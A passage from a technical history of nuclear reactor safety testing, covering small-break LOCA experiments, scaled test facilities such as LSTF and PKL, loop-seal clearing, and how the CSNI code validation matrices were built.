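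The codes did less well on timing. Before test L3-5, RELAP5 predicted that the pressure would fall to 21.5 bar in 1,119 seconds and TRAC predicted 835 seconds, but it took 2,309 seconds. Adams correctly concluded that both codes had predicted the main events in the right order, but an operator who relied on the TRAC result would expect the low-pressure pumps to start helping about 25 minutes before they could. He suggested that the break flow and the heat transfer to the steam generator were both smaller than calculated.

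### Checking the manufacturers' models

In November 1980 the NRC published its list of requirements following the accident. It required manufacturers and fuel suppliers to revise their small-break methods and to take account of LOFT and Semiscale data. Anyone with an approved emergency-cooling model also had to show that it could calculate LOFT test L3-6.

The NRC wanted these calculations to be blind, so it required the models before the test. For *Analysis of LOFT Test L3-6* (1981), Combustion Engineering filed its model on 1 December 1980, nine days before the experiment. It then received the actual starting conditions and the times of the operators' actions, and altered the model to match, for example by holding the pump speed constant. The company finished in April 1981, more than two months after the results became available, but stated that it had not used them to choose its models.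 This is a weaker test than a calculation made before anyone knows the results, though the filed model did limit what the analysts could change unnoticed.

The calculated pressure agreed well with the measured pressure for 800 seconds and then fell much too quickly. Combustion Engineering traced this to heat coming out of the vessel wall, which matters far more in LOFT than in a power plant, and to a break-flow formula that let out too much water. In the calculation, the water level was below the top of the core after about 1,300 seconds, with the pumps still on, and the cladding was a few degrees above the boiling point. The thermocouples did not show this directly, but the LOFT engineers estimated that rods without instruments had been 20 to 80 °C above the boiling point.

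The company also questioned the data. Its model had calculated a higher break flow than was reported for the first 800 seconds, so the calculated mass of water should have been too low. The calculated mass matched the reported mass instead, and the company argued that one of the two measurements had to be wrong. Kmetyk's RELAP5 calculation gives some support to this, because it also matched the mass with a break flow about 25 per cent above the reported one early in the test. Two codes from different developers could share an error, but a measured flow that was too low would explain both results.

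The staff accepted every model holder's calculations except Exxon Nuclear's, and plants with Exxon fuel remained under the 1979 order to stop the pumps promptly. The NRC concluded that the Westinghouse models still complied with Appendix K for limited pump operation after shutdown, across all licensed Westinghouse designs. One experiment, in a reactor with a single working loop, is weak support for so wide an approval.

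### The instructions that followed

The test could not show how the effect of the pumps varied with plant design. *Effect of reactor coolant pumps following a small break* describes TRAC calculations for a four-inch cold-leg break, in which a Westinghouse plant kept more water in the circuit if the pumps never stopped, and a Babcock & Wilcox plant kept more if they stopped early. *Results of semiscale pumps on/off experiments* reports six more comparisons that engineers at Idaho ran in Semiscale with 2.5 per cent breaks, three in the hot leg and three in the cold leg.

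No plant could count on its reactor coolant pumps running throughout an accident, since they might lose power or fail from pumping steam. The manufacturers also denied that the danger appeared only because licensing rules required pessimistic assumptions. Babcock & Wilcox had made one realistic calculation, which assumed that both injection pumps worked and included no extra decay heat. In that calculation, stopping the coolant pumps late still heated the cladding to between 1,040 and 1,090 °C. Combustion Engineering's few realistic calculations gave acceptable results no matter when the coolant pumps stopped, but not if one injection pump also failed.

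But stopping the pumps after every fall in pressure can make other accidents harder to manage. In January 1982 a steam generator tube burst at the Ginna plant in New York State, and the operators stopped the pumps as instructed, although forced flow would have helped them control the pressure and cool the reactor. In its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the NRC later said that it had never considered stopping the pumps the ideal solution. The staff's position in 1982 was that operators should stop the pumps once they had confirmed a LOCA and leave them on in other events, including the rupture of a single steam generator tube.

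It was difficult to tell these apart quickly. Westinghouse proposed stopping the pumps when pressure fell to a limit of roughly 90 to 110 bar, depending on the plant, and cited simulator trials in which operators did so within a minute of reaching it. Combustion Engineering preferred to stop two pumps immediately and the other two after a diagnosis. Babcock & Wilcox chose to stop the pumps when the water in the circuit came too close to its boiling point, as shown by a new control-room meter that compared temperature with pressure. NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1986) accepted this signal for the company's plants and left operators to stop the pumps by hand.

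## From 1980: what only whole-circuit experiments revealed

Once operators stop the main pumps after a small break, the water cooling the fuel moves mostly under its own weight, through pipes and tubes at many different heights. LOFT was a poor model of this because its core was less than half as tall as a plant's. In 1980 the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute responded to Three Mile Island with the ROSA-IV programme, built around a new full-height model of a plant, the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF). Laboratories in Europe and the United States ran similar rigs, and South Korea added one in 2005.

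| Facility | Country | Volume compared with the plant | Height | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTF | Japan | 1/48 | full | full |
| BETHSY | France | 1/100 | full | full |
| PKL | Germany | 1/145 | full | up to 50 bar |
| ATLAS | South Korea | 1/288 | half | full |
| SPES | Italy | 1/427 | full | full |
| LOBI | Italy (European Commission) | 1/712 | full | full |
| Semiscale (later version) | United States | 1/1,705 | full | full |

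The rigs also differ in the number and arrangement of their loops. BETHSY and SPES have three, like the French and Italian plants they represent. LSTF, LOBI and Semiscale have two, and in LOBI and Semiscale one large loop represents three of the plant's four. PKL is the only facility with four identical loops arranged symmetrically around the vessel, according to *Experimental investigation of PWR accident scenarios at the PKL test facility* (2019). PKL cannot reach full pressure, so its operators have to start many tests partway through an accident, after the pressure has fallen.

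### The Large Scale Test Facility

LSTF represents a Westinghouse plant with a thermal power of 3,423 megawatts. Its core has 1,064 electrically heated and 104 unheated rods, with the same diameter, spacing and length as the plant's fuel rods. Each of its two steam generators has 141 tubes with an average length of 20.2 metres, the same as in the plant.

LSTF's designers widened its hot and cold legs to match the plant's Froude number, u/√(gD). Each LSTF loop stands for two plant loops at 1/48 scale, so each of its pipes should carry 1/24 of the flow in a plant pipe. If the plant's pipe is λ times as wide, the water in the model has to move √λ times more slowly to match the Froude number. The model pipe's cross-section is also λ² times smaller, so its flow is λ^2.5 times smaller. Setting λ^2.5 equal to 24 gives λ = 3.56, and a pipe 207 millimetres wide, compared with 737 in the plant.

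The water now moves more slowly than in the plant, so the designers shortened the hot leg by a factor of √3.56 = 1.89, from 6.99 metres to 3.69. Water then takes as long to pass through it as in the plant, and the pipe's volume is also 1/24 of the original.

The main compromise is power, as the heaters can supply at most 10 megawatts, 14 per cent of what the scale requires. The operators therefore run the pumps at 14 per cent of the scaled flow, so that the water warms by the right amount as it passes through the core. Ten megawatts is enough to reproduce the decay heat, but the first seconds after shutdown are not realistic, because a plant's fuel is then still releasing heat stored during full power. In the test described below, the operators also sped up the pumps for the first few seconds so that the hot-leg temperature would fall as it does in a plant.

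### How a plug of water uncovers the core

When the pumps stop after a cold-leg break, water collects in the loop seal, the dip in the pipe before the pump, while steam fills the hot legs and the steam generator tubes. The core keeps making steam, and the water blocks the steam's path to the break.

The pressure above the core therefore rises slightly higher than the pressure in the cold leg and pushes down the water both in the core and on the steam generator side of the dip. Water displaced from the core flows into the downcomer and on towards the break. When the water on the steam generator side has sunk to the bottom of the bend, steam breaks through and blows much of the remaining water into the cold leg, a process called loop-seal clearing. The pressure above the core then drops, and water from the downcomer falls back into the core.

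A pressure balance gives the depth to which the core level falls. Let y be how far the level in the core lies below the cold leg, and x how far the water on the steam generator side of the dip lies below it. Assume that the downcomer and the pump side of the dip are full up to the cold leg, and ignore friction and the weight of the steam. If ρ is the density of the water, the vessel then gives

p_core − p_cold = ρgy

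The path through the steam generator gives a second expression for the same difference. Some water may hang in the uphill half of the steam generator tubes, and the steam has to support its weight as well. If this water stands h metres higher than the water in the downhill half,

p_core − p_cold = ρg(x + h)

so that y = x + h. Steam breaks through when x equals the depth of the dip, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives as 3.4 metres for LSTF.

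A core 3.66 metres tall whose top lies 1.8 metres below the cold leg roughly matches the arrangement in LSTF. With no water held up in the tubes, y reaches 3.4 metres, and 2.1 metres of water remain in the core. With h = 1.5 metres, y reaches 4.9 metres and only 0.6 metres remain. At 80 bar, water has a density of about 720 kilograms per cubic metre, so these values of y correspond to pressure differences of only 0.24 and 0.35 bar.

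These are collapsed levels, meaning the height the water would have without bubbles. In a boiling core, the mixture of water and steam stands higher. If steam fills 40 per cent of the mixture, 2.1 metres of water swell to about 3.4 metres and wet nearly the whole core. But 0.6 metres swell to only about one metre, which leaves almost three-quarters of the rods in steam.

Osakabe, Chauliac and colleagues (1987), in *Core Liquid Level Depression due to Manometric Effect*, compared cold-leg breaks of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent in LSTF. In all three, the core level dropped and then recovered just after the loop seal cleared, when about 30 per cent of the circuit's water was left. With the 5 per cent break, the collapsed level fell nearly to the bottom of the core and the rods dried out, but they stayed wet with the other two. Water collected in the uphill tubes mainly because steam condensed there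 and steam rising from below kept the condensate from draining, which is the same flooding that Creare and Mannheim measured in downcomers.

Kumamaru, Mimura and colleagues (1991) extended the range to breaks from 0.5 to 10 per cent. For breaks smaller than 2.5 per cent, the lowest core level matched the lowest point of the dip, as the balance predicts when h is zero. Whether the episode is harmless thus depends on the hold-up in the steam generators, which varies with break size.

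Factors other than break size also affect the outcome. In another LSTF test with a 10 per cent break and no high-pressure injection, SB-CL-09, the rods did overheat. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2008) reports that the heaters were switched off at 111 seconds to limit the temperature, and that the upper half of the core stayed uncovered for another 42 seconds, even though the loop seal had cleared. The position of the break on the pipe also matters. Asaka, Kumamaru and colleagues (1988) tested 2.5 per cent breaks at the side, bottom and top of the cold leg, and found that the seal cleared later with the break at the bottom than at the side, because more water had to leave first.

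Steam can also bypass the loop seal through small gaps between the top of the vessel and the downcomer. Two Semiscale tests published by the NRC had the same 5 per cent break, but the initial flow along this route was 0.9 per cent of the core flow in S-LH-1 and 3.0 per cent in S-LH-2. A wider gap relieves the pressure above the core, so a calculation has to model this small leakage path accurately to predict how far the core will uncover.

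### Test SB-CL-18

The best-known LSTF experiment on loop-seal clearing is SB-CL-18, which the Japanese team ran in 1988. It later became one of the CSNI's International Standard Problems, which Karwat (2000) summarises. The break was a hole in the side of one cold leg, equal to 5 per cent of the leg's cross-sectional area. The operators assumed that the plant had lost outside power and had no working high-pressure injection or emergency feedwater to the steam generators.

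Pressure in the reactor circuit fell from 155 bar to about 130 bar, the level that triggers the shutdown signal, nine seconds after the break. The core began to uncover at 120 seconds. Both loop seals cleared at 140 seconds, and the core was covered again at 155 seconds, according to the NEA's *ROSA-IV/SB-CL-18, Large Scale Test Facility, 5% Cold-Leg Break Test* (2010). The average-power rods reached a peak temperature of about 407 °C.

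At 180 seconds the pressure in the reactor circuit fell below that in the steam generators, which then returned heat to the circuit instead of removing it. Water continued to boil away, and at 420 seconds the core began to uncover a second time. The accumulators started at 455 seconds, once the pressure had fallen to 45 bar, and had refilled the core by 540 seconds. Both times the rods were in steam for at most a couple of minutes. The first uncovering happened because water was held elsewhere in the circuit, and it ended without any injection, whereas the second was caused by a shortage of water and ended only because the accumulators injected more.

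Korean engineers calculated the test with two versions of RELAP5, in an assessment published by the NRC:

| Event (seconds after the break) | Measured | RELAP5/MOD2 | RELAP5/MOD3 | MOD3, finer cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core first uncovers | 120 | 170 | 100 | 120 |
| Loop seals clear | 140 | 195 | 135 | 150 |
| Core uncovers again | 420 | 360 | 300 | 340 |
| Accumulators start | 455 | 420 | 365 | 370 |

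MOD2 calculated too much water in the uphill tubes and too little flow out of the break between 50 and 150 seconds. It cleared the loop seals almost a minute late and predicted that the average rods would reach 477 °C, which was 70 °C too high. MOD3 had a new formula for the friction between steam and water and predicted the hold-up well, but its loop seals never emptied completely. Doubling the number of cells in the steam generators and loop seals mostly fixed this, though some water remained on the pump side. Every version predicted the second uncovering and the start of accumulator injection too early.

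The measured break flow was also suspect, because MOD3 appeared to underpredict it yet matched the total mass lost. It matters more to a plant operator that an error in modelling the steam generator, some 15 metres above the core, changed the calculated fuel temperature. A friction test in a single pipe could have shown that the formula was inaccurate, but not that the error would delay the clearing of a loop seal.

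### Natural circulation as the water drains

In many small breaks, the steam generators have to remove part of the decay heat without help from the pumps. While the circuit is full, hot water rises from the core to the steam generators, cools, becomes heavier and sinks. The steady flow W follows from two conditions. The heat P equals W × c × ΔT, where c is the heat capacity of the water and ΔT the temperature rise through the core. The difference in weight between the cold and hot columns equals the friction, RW²:

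(dρ/dT) ΔT gH = RW²

Here dρ/dT is the density lost per degree of warming, H is the height of the steam generator's cooling zone above the core, and R is the resistance of the circuit. Eliminating ΔT shows that W is proportional to the cube root of the power.

For a 3,420-megawatt plant one hour after shutdown, P is 35 megawatts. A pump pressure of 6 bar at the full flow of 16,700 kilograms per second gives an estimate of R. If H is 10 metres and dρ/dT is 1.9 kilograms per cubic metre per °C, the flow is about 800 kilograms per second, or 5 per cent of the pumped flow, and the water warms by only 8 °C. Stopped pumps add resistance, so the real flow would be somewhat lower.

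When the circuit loses water, the flow at first increases because steam bubbles in the hot legs and the uphill tubes make that side much lighter. If steam fills a fifth of the hot column, the column's density drops by about 140 kilograms per cubic metre, nearly ten times the drop caused by an 8 °C temperature difference. As more water drains, steam gathers at the top of the U-shaped tubes and breaks the continuous column of water, and the flow collapses.

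Heat removal nevertheless continues by reflux condensation, the two-way flow of steam and condensate that UPTF tested in its hot leg. A kilogram of steam at 70 bar releases about 1.5 megajoules when it condenses, so 23 kilograms per second remove the same 35 megawatts. A flow meter in the loop might show almost no flow while the core is adequately cooled, provided that water still covers the core.

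Experimenters map these stages by draining a rig in steps. In BETHSY test 4.1a TC, which the NRC describes in a study of the TRACE code, the operators withdrew a set amount of water fourteen times and let the circuit settle after each, which gave fifteen steady states from a full circuit down to 38 per cent of the water. In tests of this kind the flow usually peaks when 80 to 90 per cent of the water is left, often at about twice its full-circuit value, and is close to zero at about 60 per cent. The changeover is less regular when the circuit drains continuously. In the three LSTF breaks that Osakabe and colleagues studied, two-phase circulation ended with 40 to 60 per cent of the water left.

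The mapping tests clearly show a code's weaknesses, although they do not reproduce an accident because the rig has time to settle at each step. A code that gets the flow right at 100 and 40 per cent may still misplace the peak between them, and so predict that reflux starts too early or too late.

### Tubes that flow backwards

In LSTF and other rigs with many steam generator tubes, experimenters found that during natural circulation water flowed backwards through some of the tubes, from the outlet to the inlet, although all the tubes run in parallel between the same two chambers.

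The cause lies in the pressure difference across a single tube. Water entering it is hot and cools as it climbs, so the uphill half is lighter than the downhill half and the tube helps to pull the water through:

p_in − p_out = aW² − B(W)

The first term is friction, and B is the extra weight of the water in the downhill half. At very low flow the water cools to the temperature of the secondary side within the first metre or so, so both halves weigh almost the same and B is close to zero. As the flow increases, the hot water reaches further up the tube and B grows. Over a range of low flows B grows faster than friction, so p_in − p_out is negative and becomes more negative as the flow rises.

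Flow in that range is unstable. If the flow in one tube drops slightly, the tube loses some of its driving force and slows further, while neighbouring tubes take up the lost flow. The outlet chamber is now at a slightly higher pressure than the inlet chamber, so the flow in the slow tube reverses. Cool water from the outlet then fills the tube, the water in its two halves weighs the same, and the reversed flow is stable.

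The reversed tubes carry cooled water back to the inlet chamber, where it mixes with the water arriving from the core. Only the remaining tubes contribute to the circulation, which raises the resistance and lowers the total flow. A code that models all the tubes as a single channel cannot calculate this, because one channel has only one direction of flow. Bestion and colleagues count the effect of reversed tubes on natural circulation among the significant achievements of scaling research. Small rigs are a poor guide to this effect because a steam generator with a handful of tubes can show only a few of the possible flow patterns, while a plant has more than 3,000 tubes of many lengths.

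### Slugs of water without boron

The water in a pressurised water reactor contains dissolved boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons. In a cooled-down reactor, the control rods alone may not be enough to keep the chain reaction from restarting. Steam from boiling water carries almost no boric acid, so the water that condenses in the steam generators during reflux condensation is nearly free of boron.

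Water that condenses in the uphill half of the tubes runs back towards the core and mixes there, while water from the downhill half collects in the loop seal. At 40 bar, 35 megawatts of decay heat produce about 20 kilograms of steam per second. If half of it condenses on the downhill side, each of four loops receives about 2.5 kilograms per second, which fills a loop seal of 3.5 cubic metres in less than 20 minutes. When the emergency pumps later refill the circuit, natural circulation starts again and pushes this water towards the core as a slug.

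Engineers at Erlangen studied the sequence in PKL in the 2000s. PKL has four loops, each with its own pump and steam generator (Umminger, 2012). This layout was important because natural circulation did not restart in all the loops at the same moment, so the slugs did not set off together. A safety analysis that assumes four slugs arriving at once is therefore pessimistic on this point, although the loops may restart in a different order in another accident.

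Experimenters could have measured the condensation, the filling of the loop seal and the mixing separately, but the timing of the restart required the whole circuit, since it depended on how quickly each steam generator filled and on the pressure that all the loops shared. PKL could not reproduce the final step, in which the slug mixes with borated water in the downcomer before it reaches the core, because this depends on three-dimensional flow and the PKL vessel has full height but only 1/145 of the volume. Engineers studied this step in separate mixing models with realistic proportions and passed the results to codes that calculate the neutron reaction.

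### Thermocouples that warned too late

After Three Mile Island, plants relied on thermocouples just above the core to detect when the fuel was uncovered. Steam leaves a wet core at the boiling point, so if the thermocouples read well above it, the steam must have passed over dry, hot rods. Under many emergency procedures, operators open the steam generators' relief valves when the reading passes a set value. This cools the reactor circuit and lowers its pressure until the accumulators can inject.

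In the earlier LSTF test of a 10 per cent break, all the core-exit thermocouples stayed at the boiling point while the rods below them heated up, mainly because water falling back from the steam generators wet the thermocouples. JAEA warned that the effect might differ in a plant, because the structures above a plant's core differ from those in LSTF.

Test 6-1 of the OECD's ROSA project, which began in 2005, showed that the delay could occur without falling water. It simulated the loss of a control-rod nozzle from the top of the vessel, a hole equal to 1.9 per cent of the cold leg's area, again without high-pressure injection. The operators were to open the steam generator relief valves when the core exit reached 350 °C. No water fell onto the thermocouples during the heat-up, yet they registered the overheating about 230 seconds late and read far below the temperature of the hottest rods.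 By the time the operators opened the valves, the rods were so hot that the facility's protection system cut the power to save the heaters.

The delay arises as steam travels from the rods to the instruments. Little steam flows when the water in the core is only boiling away, and it loses heat to the cold metal above the core. Steam from the hot centre also mixes with cooler steam from the edges. If the hottest rods heat up by 1 °C per second, their temperature rises by 230 °C during a 230-second delay without the operators seeing it. A bundle of rods in a laboratory channel would have lacked both the cool outer region and the metal above the core.

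An NEA working group then compared several facilities and found that the gap between the core-exit reading and the peak cladding temperature varied among them. This led to a joint test in LSTF and PKL, with a small hot-leg break and the same rescue action triggered by the core-exit thermocouples. A plant that uses these thermocouples therefore needs a trigger temperature low enough to allow for the delay, and a water-level measurement in the vessel would give operators an independent signal.

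### One break in four facilities

Running the same accident in rigs of different sizes is the most direct way to find out whether size affects the result. Bestion and colleagues list such counterpart tests in BETHSY, LOBI, LSTF, SPES and the Russian facility PSB. The first four simulated a break of about 6 per cent in a cold leg, without high-pressure injection.

The teams matched the starting pressure and scaled the break, the accumulators and the power to the volume of each rig. They had to run the common test at about a tenth of full power, because BETHSY's heaters supply only 3 of the 28 megawatts that its scale would require. They also ran the break from full power in LOBI and SPES, which could reach it.

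All four facilities went through the same sequence. The pressure fell quickly, then levelled off just above steam generator pressure. The loop seals cleared, the pressure began to fall again, the core boiled down and the accumulators refilled it. The pressure curves were close across a fifteenfold range of volume scales, from 1/712 to 1/48.

The fuel temperatures agreed less well. The rigs differed in whether the rods dried out, for how long, and how hot they became. Their dimensions explain some of this variation. The NEA's data sheets, *BETHSY (IET facility)* and *PKL-III (IET facility)*, give the depth of the loop seal as 2.2 metres in BETHSY and 3.4 metres in PKL, the same as in LSTF. By the balance y = x + h, the core level in BETHSY should fall 1.2 metres less before the seal clears. This reflects a real difference between French plants and American or German ones, not a fault of the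 experiment.

Other reasons are scaling distortions. A full-height pipe with 1/712 of the plant's cross-section, as in LOBI, has about 27 times as much wall per litre of water as the plant's pipe, compared with seven times at LSTF's scale of 1/48. The metal in LOBI therefore gave its water much more heat as the pressure fell. A 6 per cent break is also about 2.5 centimetres across in LSTF but 6 millimetres in LOBI, and water has less time to boil on its way through a smaller hole.

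The agreement among the four rigs is good evidence that the order of events in a small break does not depend on size within this range. A code that misses one of these events in any of the rigs has a fault that probably matters in a plant. The agreement is weaker evidence about the effects of design features the rigs share. All four keep full height and reduce the cross-section, so a process that needs a wide vessel, such as the uneven flow in the full-size downcomer at Mannheim, would be missing from every one.

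Comparison with ATLAS is more demanding because its designers halved the height and made it wider in proportion. Water takes 1/√2 as long to fall half the distance, so events in ATLAS should happen about 1.4 times as fast, and analysts have to stretch its time scale by that factor before comparing its measurements with those from LSTF. In 2023 the NRC published a study of a 13 per cent cold-leg break run in both facilities, with the emergency injection working and the emergency feedwater to the steam generators failed.

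## 1984 to 2001: how the CSNI validation matrices were built

By the early 1980s, a team checking a system code could choose from hundreds of experiments, from tests in small laboratory pipes to tests in the full-size vessel at Marviken. Different teams could choose different experiments, so when two codes passed their tests, a regulator could not tell whether the tests were equally hard. The CSNI, which had brought together specialists from the OECD countries since 1973, set out to agree on a common set of experiments.

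### The integral matrices of 1984 to 1987

A CSNI task group wrote a matrix for pressurised water reactors, *CSNI validation matrix for the assessment*, in 1984 and another for boiling water reactors a year later. In *CSNI validation matrix for the assessment of thermal-hydraulic codes for BWR LOCA*, D'Auria (1985) recalls that the members first had to settle what validation should require, and that they gave particular weight to experimental data and scaling. In March 1987 the CSNI published a joint matrix for both types of reactor.

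In 1984 the group also decided to limit the matrix to integral tests. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the group assumed that code developers would compare their codes with separate-effects tests themselves and document the results. That seemed reasonable, because developers need data from heated rod bundles to fit a formula for reflood. Integral tests take far more work to model, and a developer could finish a code without calculating any of them.

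The assumption proved unrealistic because a developer's comparison covers only one version of the code and one range of conditions. Aksan points out that even a well-conceived model may need refining once people apply it more widely, and each refinement calls for a new comparison. RELAP5/MOD3, for instance, used a different formula for steam-water friction than MOD2, so a comparison made with MOD2 did not show how well MOD3 calculated that friction.

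Growing interest in realistic calculations also changed what analysts needed from the tests. A realistic calculation must include an estimate of its own error. Aksan notes that most methods build this estimate from the errors in individual phenomena; an integral test shows only the combined effect of those errors.

In 1988 the task group therefore formed a writing group to draw up a matrix of separate-effects tests. It decided to make this a separate matrix instead of extending the 1987 one.

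### From 67 phenomena to 2,094 tests

Six people from Switzerland, Italy, Germany, France, Britain and Sweden wrote the separate-effects matrix. They finished in 1993, and the CSNI published the two volumes in 1994. They spent much of the time on the method, which they worked out between 1991 and mid-1993.

The separate-effects matrix began with a list of 67 phenomena, drawn partly from the 1987 matrix and a 1989 CSNI report on emergency cooling. According to *Separate Effects Test Matrix*, the list covers what can happen in design-basis accidents. It includes a new group of "basic phenomena", such as the friction between steam and water. Some entries refer to one component, so critical flow in valves is listed separately from other critical flow. This division makes sense because a formula can hold in one place and fail in another, as the flooding tests at Mannheim showed for the hot leg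 and the downcomer.

For each phenomenon, the matrix report describes what happens, why it matters for safety, how well experimenters can measure it and how well codes could predict it at the time. Users of the matrix can therefore see whether a poor result points to a fault in one code or a gap in general knowledge.

Loop-seal clearing is on this list, although it is a behaviour of the whole circuit. A test of the pipe bend alone can show how much water a given flow of steam blows out and how much stays behind. This is useful, since RELAP5/MOD3 left too much water in the loop seals when it calculated the LSTF test SB-CL-18. But such a test covers only part of the entry, because it cannot show when the seal clears or how far the core level has fallen by then.

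The next step was a catalogue of 187 facilities, compiled from information that laboratories were invited to send and from published work. Information sheets could be produced for 113 of these, and they make up the second volume. Each sheet gives the facility's purpose, geometry, range of conditions, instruments, documentation and previous uses.

With the phenomena along one side and the facilities along the other, the cross-reference matrix has 67 × 187 = 12,529 boxes. Each box contains one of three grades, which the Nuclear Energy Agency defines as follows:

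- Suitable for model validation: the experimenters designed the facility to reproduce the phenomenon as it would occur in a plant, and gave it enough instruments.
- Limited suitability: the design has the same aim, but the scaling is imperfect, the fluid is different or the instruments are insufficient.
- Not suitable.

By this definition, the air-water flooding tests at Dartmouth College would rate as limited, however careful the measurements were. Each row of the matrix shows how many facilities have studied a phenomenon, and each column shows how many phenomena a facility covers.

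A grade does not give the pressure, size or flow rate of the tests, so there is also a table for each phenomenon with the range of conditions in each relevant facility. These 67 tables include 137 facilities, so at least 24 facilities had no information sheet. Krištof's lecture mentions a minimum of three facilities for each phenomenon.

Beside each facility the authors could note one or more of eight reasons for choosing it:

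1. The writing group knew it well.
2. Its boundary conditions were clear.
3. It had good measurements.
4. It had good documentation.
5. Developers had already used the data.
6. The data suited independent assessment.
7. The tests covered an important range of some parameter.
8. The tests showed the effect of one particular parameter.

The fifth and sixth reasons conflict. Because validation has to use independent data, a test used to develop RELAP5 may be an independent check for a German code but not for RELAP5. The matrix does not identify which tests are independent, because this differs from code to code, so each team has to look up where its own formulas came from. The first reason may also have favoured experiments familiar in the authors' own countries, even though the catalogue included facilities from across the OECD.

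In the last step the authors chose individual tests from these facilities, paying particular attention to differences in size. The final matrix contains 2,094 tests, or about 31 per phenomenon, counting each test once. Krištof gives 185 facilities and 1,094 tests, but these are probably slips, since Aksan and the agency agree on the higher figures. Aksan regards calculating the tests for the phenomena that a code has to cover as "a basic step" towards qualifying it, but he does not expect a team to calculate every test in the matrix.

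### The integral matrix of 1996

A new writing group began to revise the integral matrix in 1994 and finished in July 1996. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Integral Test Facility Validation Matrix for the Assessment of Thermal-Hydraulic codes* (1996), the group first identified the main phenomena in each kind of accident, then specified types of test, chose facilities that could reproduce those phenomena and finally selected the experiments.

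The revised matrix covers eight classes of accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Integral Test Facility Validation Matrix* (1997), a catalogue entry for the report, lists six for pressurised water reactors: large breaks, small and intermediate breaks, small and intermediate breaks in plants with once-through steam generators (the straight-tube design used at Three Mile Island), transients, transients during shutdown, and accident management before the core is damaged. The other two are LOCAs and transients in boiling water reactors.

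Each class contains several types of test. For large breaks these are blowdown, refill and reflood. For shutdown they include loss of cooling while the circuit is partly drained for maintenance. The accident-management tests include restarting the main pumps when the circuit is mostly full of steam, a situation similar to the one operators faced at Three Mile Island.

Krištof reproduces the matrix for small and intermediate breaks, which lists 24 phenomena and seven types of test: two steady tests of heat transport, breaks that the high-pressure pumps can make up for, breaks that they cannot, intermediate breaks, pressuriser leaks and steam generator tube ruptures. Its nine sources of data are seven integral facilities (LOFT, LSTF, BETHSY, PKL, SPES, LOBI and Semiscale), UPTF, which ran a later programme on transients, and real power plants.

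The integral-effects matrix combines three tables. One shows which phenomena occur, fully or partly, in each type of test. Another grades how suitable each facility is for checking a code on each phenomenon. The third shows which types of test each facility has run. A user can start from an accident, find the phenomena that matter, and look for a facility that simulated the accident and measured those phenomena well. The separate-effects matrix has no accident classes, because the physics of a phenomenon such as critical flow is the same in all of them.

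Five rows from the small-break matrix give an idea of how uneven the coverage was:

| Phenomenon | Types of test in which it fully occurs | Integral facilities suitable for checking it | UPTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break flow | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | limited |
| Separation of steam and water at a pipe junction | 2 of 7 | none (6 limited) | suitable |
| Loop-seal clearing | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | suitable |
| Flow in the pipe to the pressuriser | 2 of 7 | none (7 limited) | suitable |
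| Boron mixing and transport | 6 of 7 | none | limited |

In the matrix, boron mixing and transport was relevant to almost every type of small-break test, but none of the seven integral facilities could provide suitable data. The PKL experiments on slugs of boron-free water came in the following decade. Water trapped in the pipe to the pressuriser had misled the operators in 1979, but 17 years later only UPTF, with its full-size pipes, was rated suitable for checking how a code calculates this trapping.

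Individual experiments were chosen according to whether the facility and the test were typical of a real reactor, whether the data were complete and well documented, and whether the test concerned a recognised safety issue and clearly showed the phenomenon. Where possible, each phenomenon was to be covered by tests at different scales. Counterpart tests and International Standard Problems, the CSNI exercises in which many groups calculate the same experiment, had high priority. The tests were also meant to challenge the codes. A list made up only of tests that codes already calculated well would be of little use.

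The matrix includes real plants as a source of data because some of these accidents have happened in them. It lists plant data for pressuriser leaks and steam generator tube ruptures, and one such rupture, at Doel 2 in Belgium, became a Standard Problem in 1988. But it does not list plants as suitable for checking break flow, presumably because their instruments cannot measure it.

### Break flow from row to test

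A code team might want to simulate a hole with 6 per cent of the cold leg's cross-sectional area. In a plant with a cold leg 737 millimetres across, this hole would be about 18 centimetres wide.

The team would look under critical flow in the separate-effects matrix for tests that span the relevant pressures, water temperatures relative to boiling, steam fractions, and hole sizes and lengths. Marviken meets several of the stated selection criteria, such as clear boundary conditions and a range of nozzle proportions, and some of its nozzles were larger than the hole in question. But the Marviken vessel started at only about 50 bar, and in SB-CL-18, which had a slightly smaller break, the pressure took more than seven minutes to fall to 45 bar. The team would therefore need other tests at higher pressure, usually with much smaller nozzles, to cover the period in which most of the water escapes.

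The break-flow row of the integral matrix covers five types of test and seven facilities. The priority given to counterpart tests then favours the 6 per cent cold-leg break, which was tested in four of those facilities: BL-34 in LOBI, SP-SB-03 in SPES, 6.2 TC in BETHSY and SB-CL-21 in LSTF. The plant's break is larger than any in these tests and smaller than Marviken's largest nozzles, so a code that calculates both groups well interpolates break size instead of extrapolating it, but only by combining results at different pressures.

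The team still has to know whether water or mostly steam reaches the hole, and the integral matrix is much weaker on this point. Its row for separation at pipe junctions, which includes the effect on break flow, rates no integral facility as fully suitable. The team could have a well-tested formula for critical flow and still calculate the wrong outflow because it feeds the formula the wrong mixture of water and steam. If the result for SB-CL-21 is poor, the Marviken comparison helps the team decide whether the error comes from the formula or the mixture.

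### Limits that the authors admitted

Aksan acknowledges that the chosen tests cover the range of the available experiments, which is not always the range of conditions in a plant, as with the pressure at Marviken. He also warns that people cannot always tell how satisfactory a set of data is until someone uses it to check a code. Combustion Engineering, for example, had come to doubt the measured break flow in LOFT test L3-6 only through its own calculation. A test's place in the matrix therefore reflects a judgement about its design and records and does not guarantee good data.

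The developers of the separate-effects matrix described it as a first attempt that needed regular updating, and acknowledged that they had not reached all the world's data. *The best estimate codes applied to VVER calculations validation methodology*, for example, points to Ukrainian separate-effects experiments missing from the CSNI matrices. The matrix was also meant for openly available data, and manufacturers do not publish all their tests. Some of the selected data later became hard to find, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Code Validation Matrix* warns users that part of the collection is missing.

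In November 1996 several of the authors completed an evaluation of the separate-effects matrix, which the Nuclear Energy Agency published the following year. They compared the range of the data, the quality of the measurements, the scaling and the ability of codes to predict each phenomenon. Aksan lists seven areas in which they found a need for more experiments:

- pressure drops where a flow passage changes shape suddenly
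- critical flow in valves
- separation of steam and water at branches
- the movement of the quench front along fuel rods
- unstable flow between parallel channels in boiling water reactors
- boron mixing and transport
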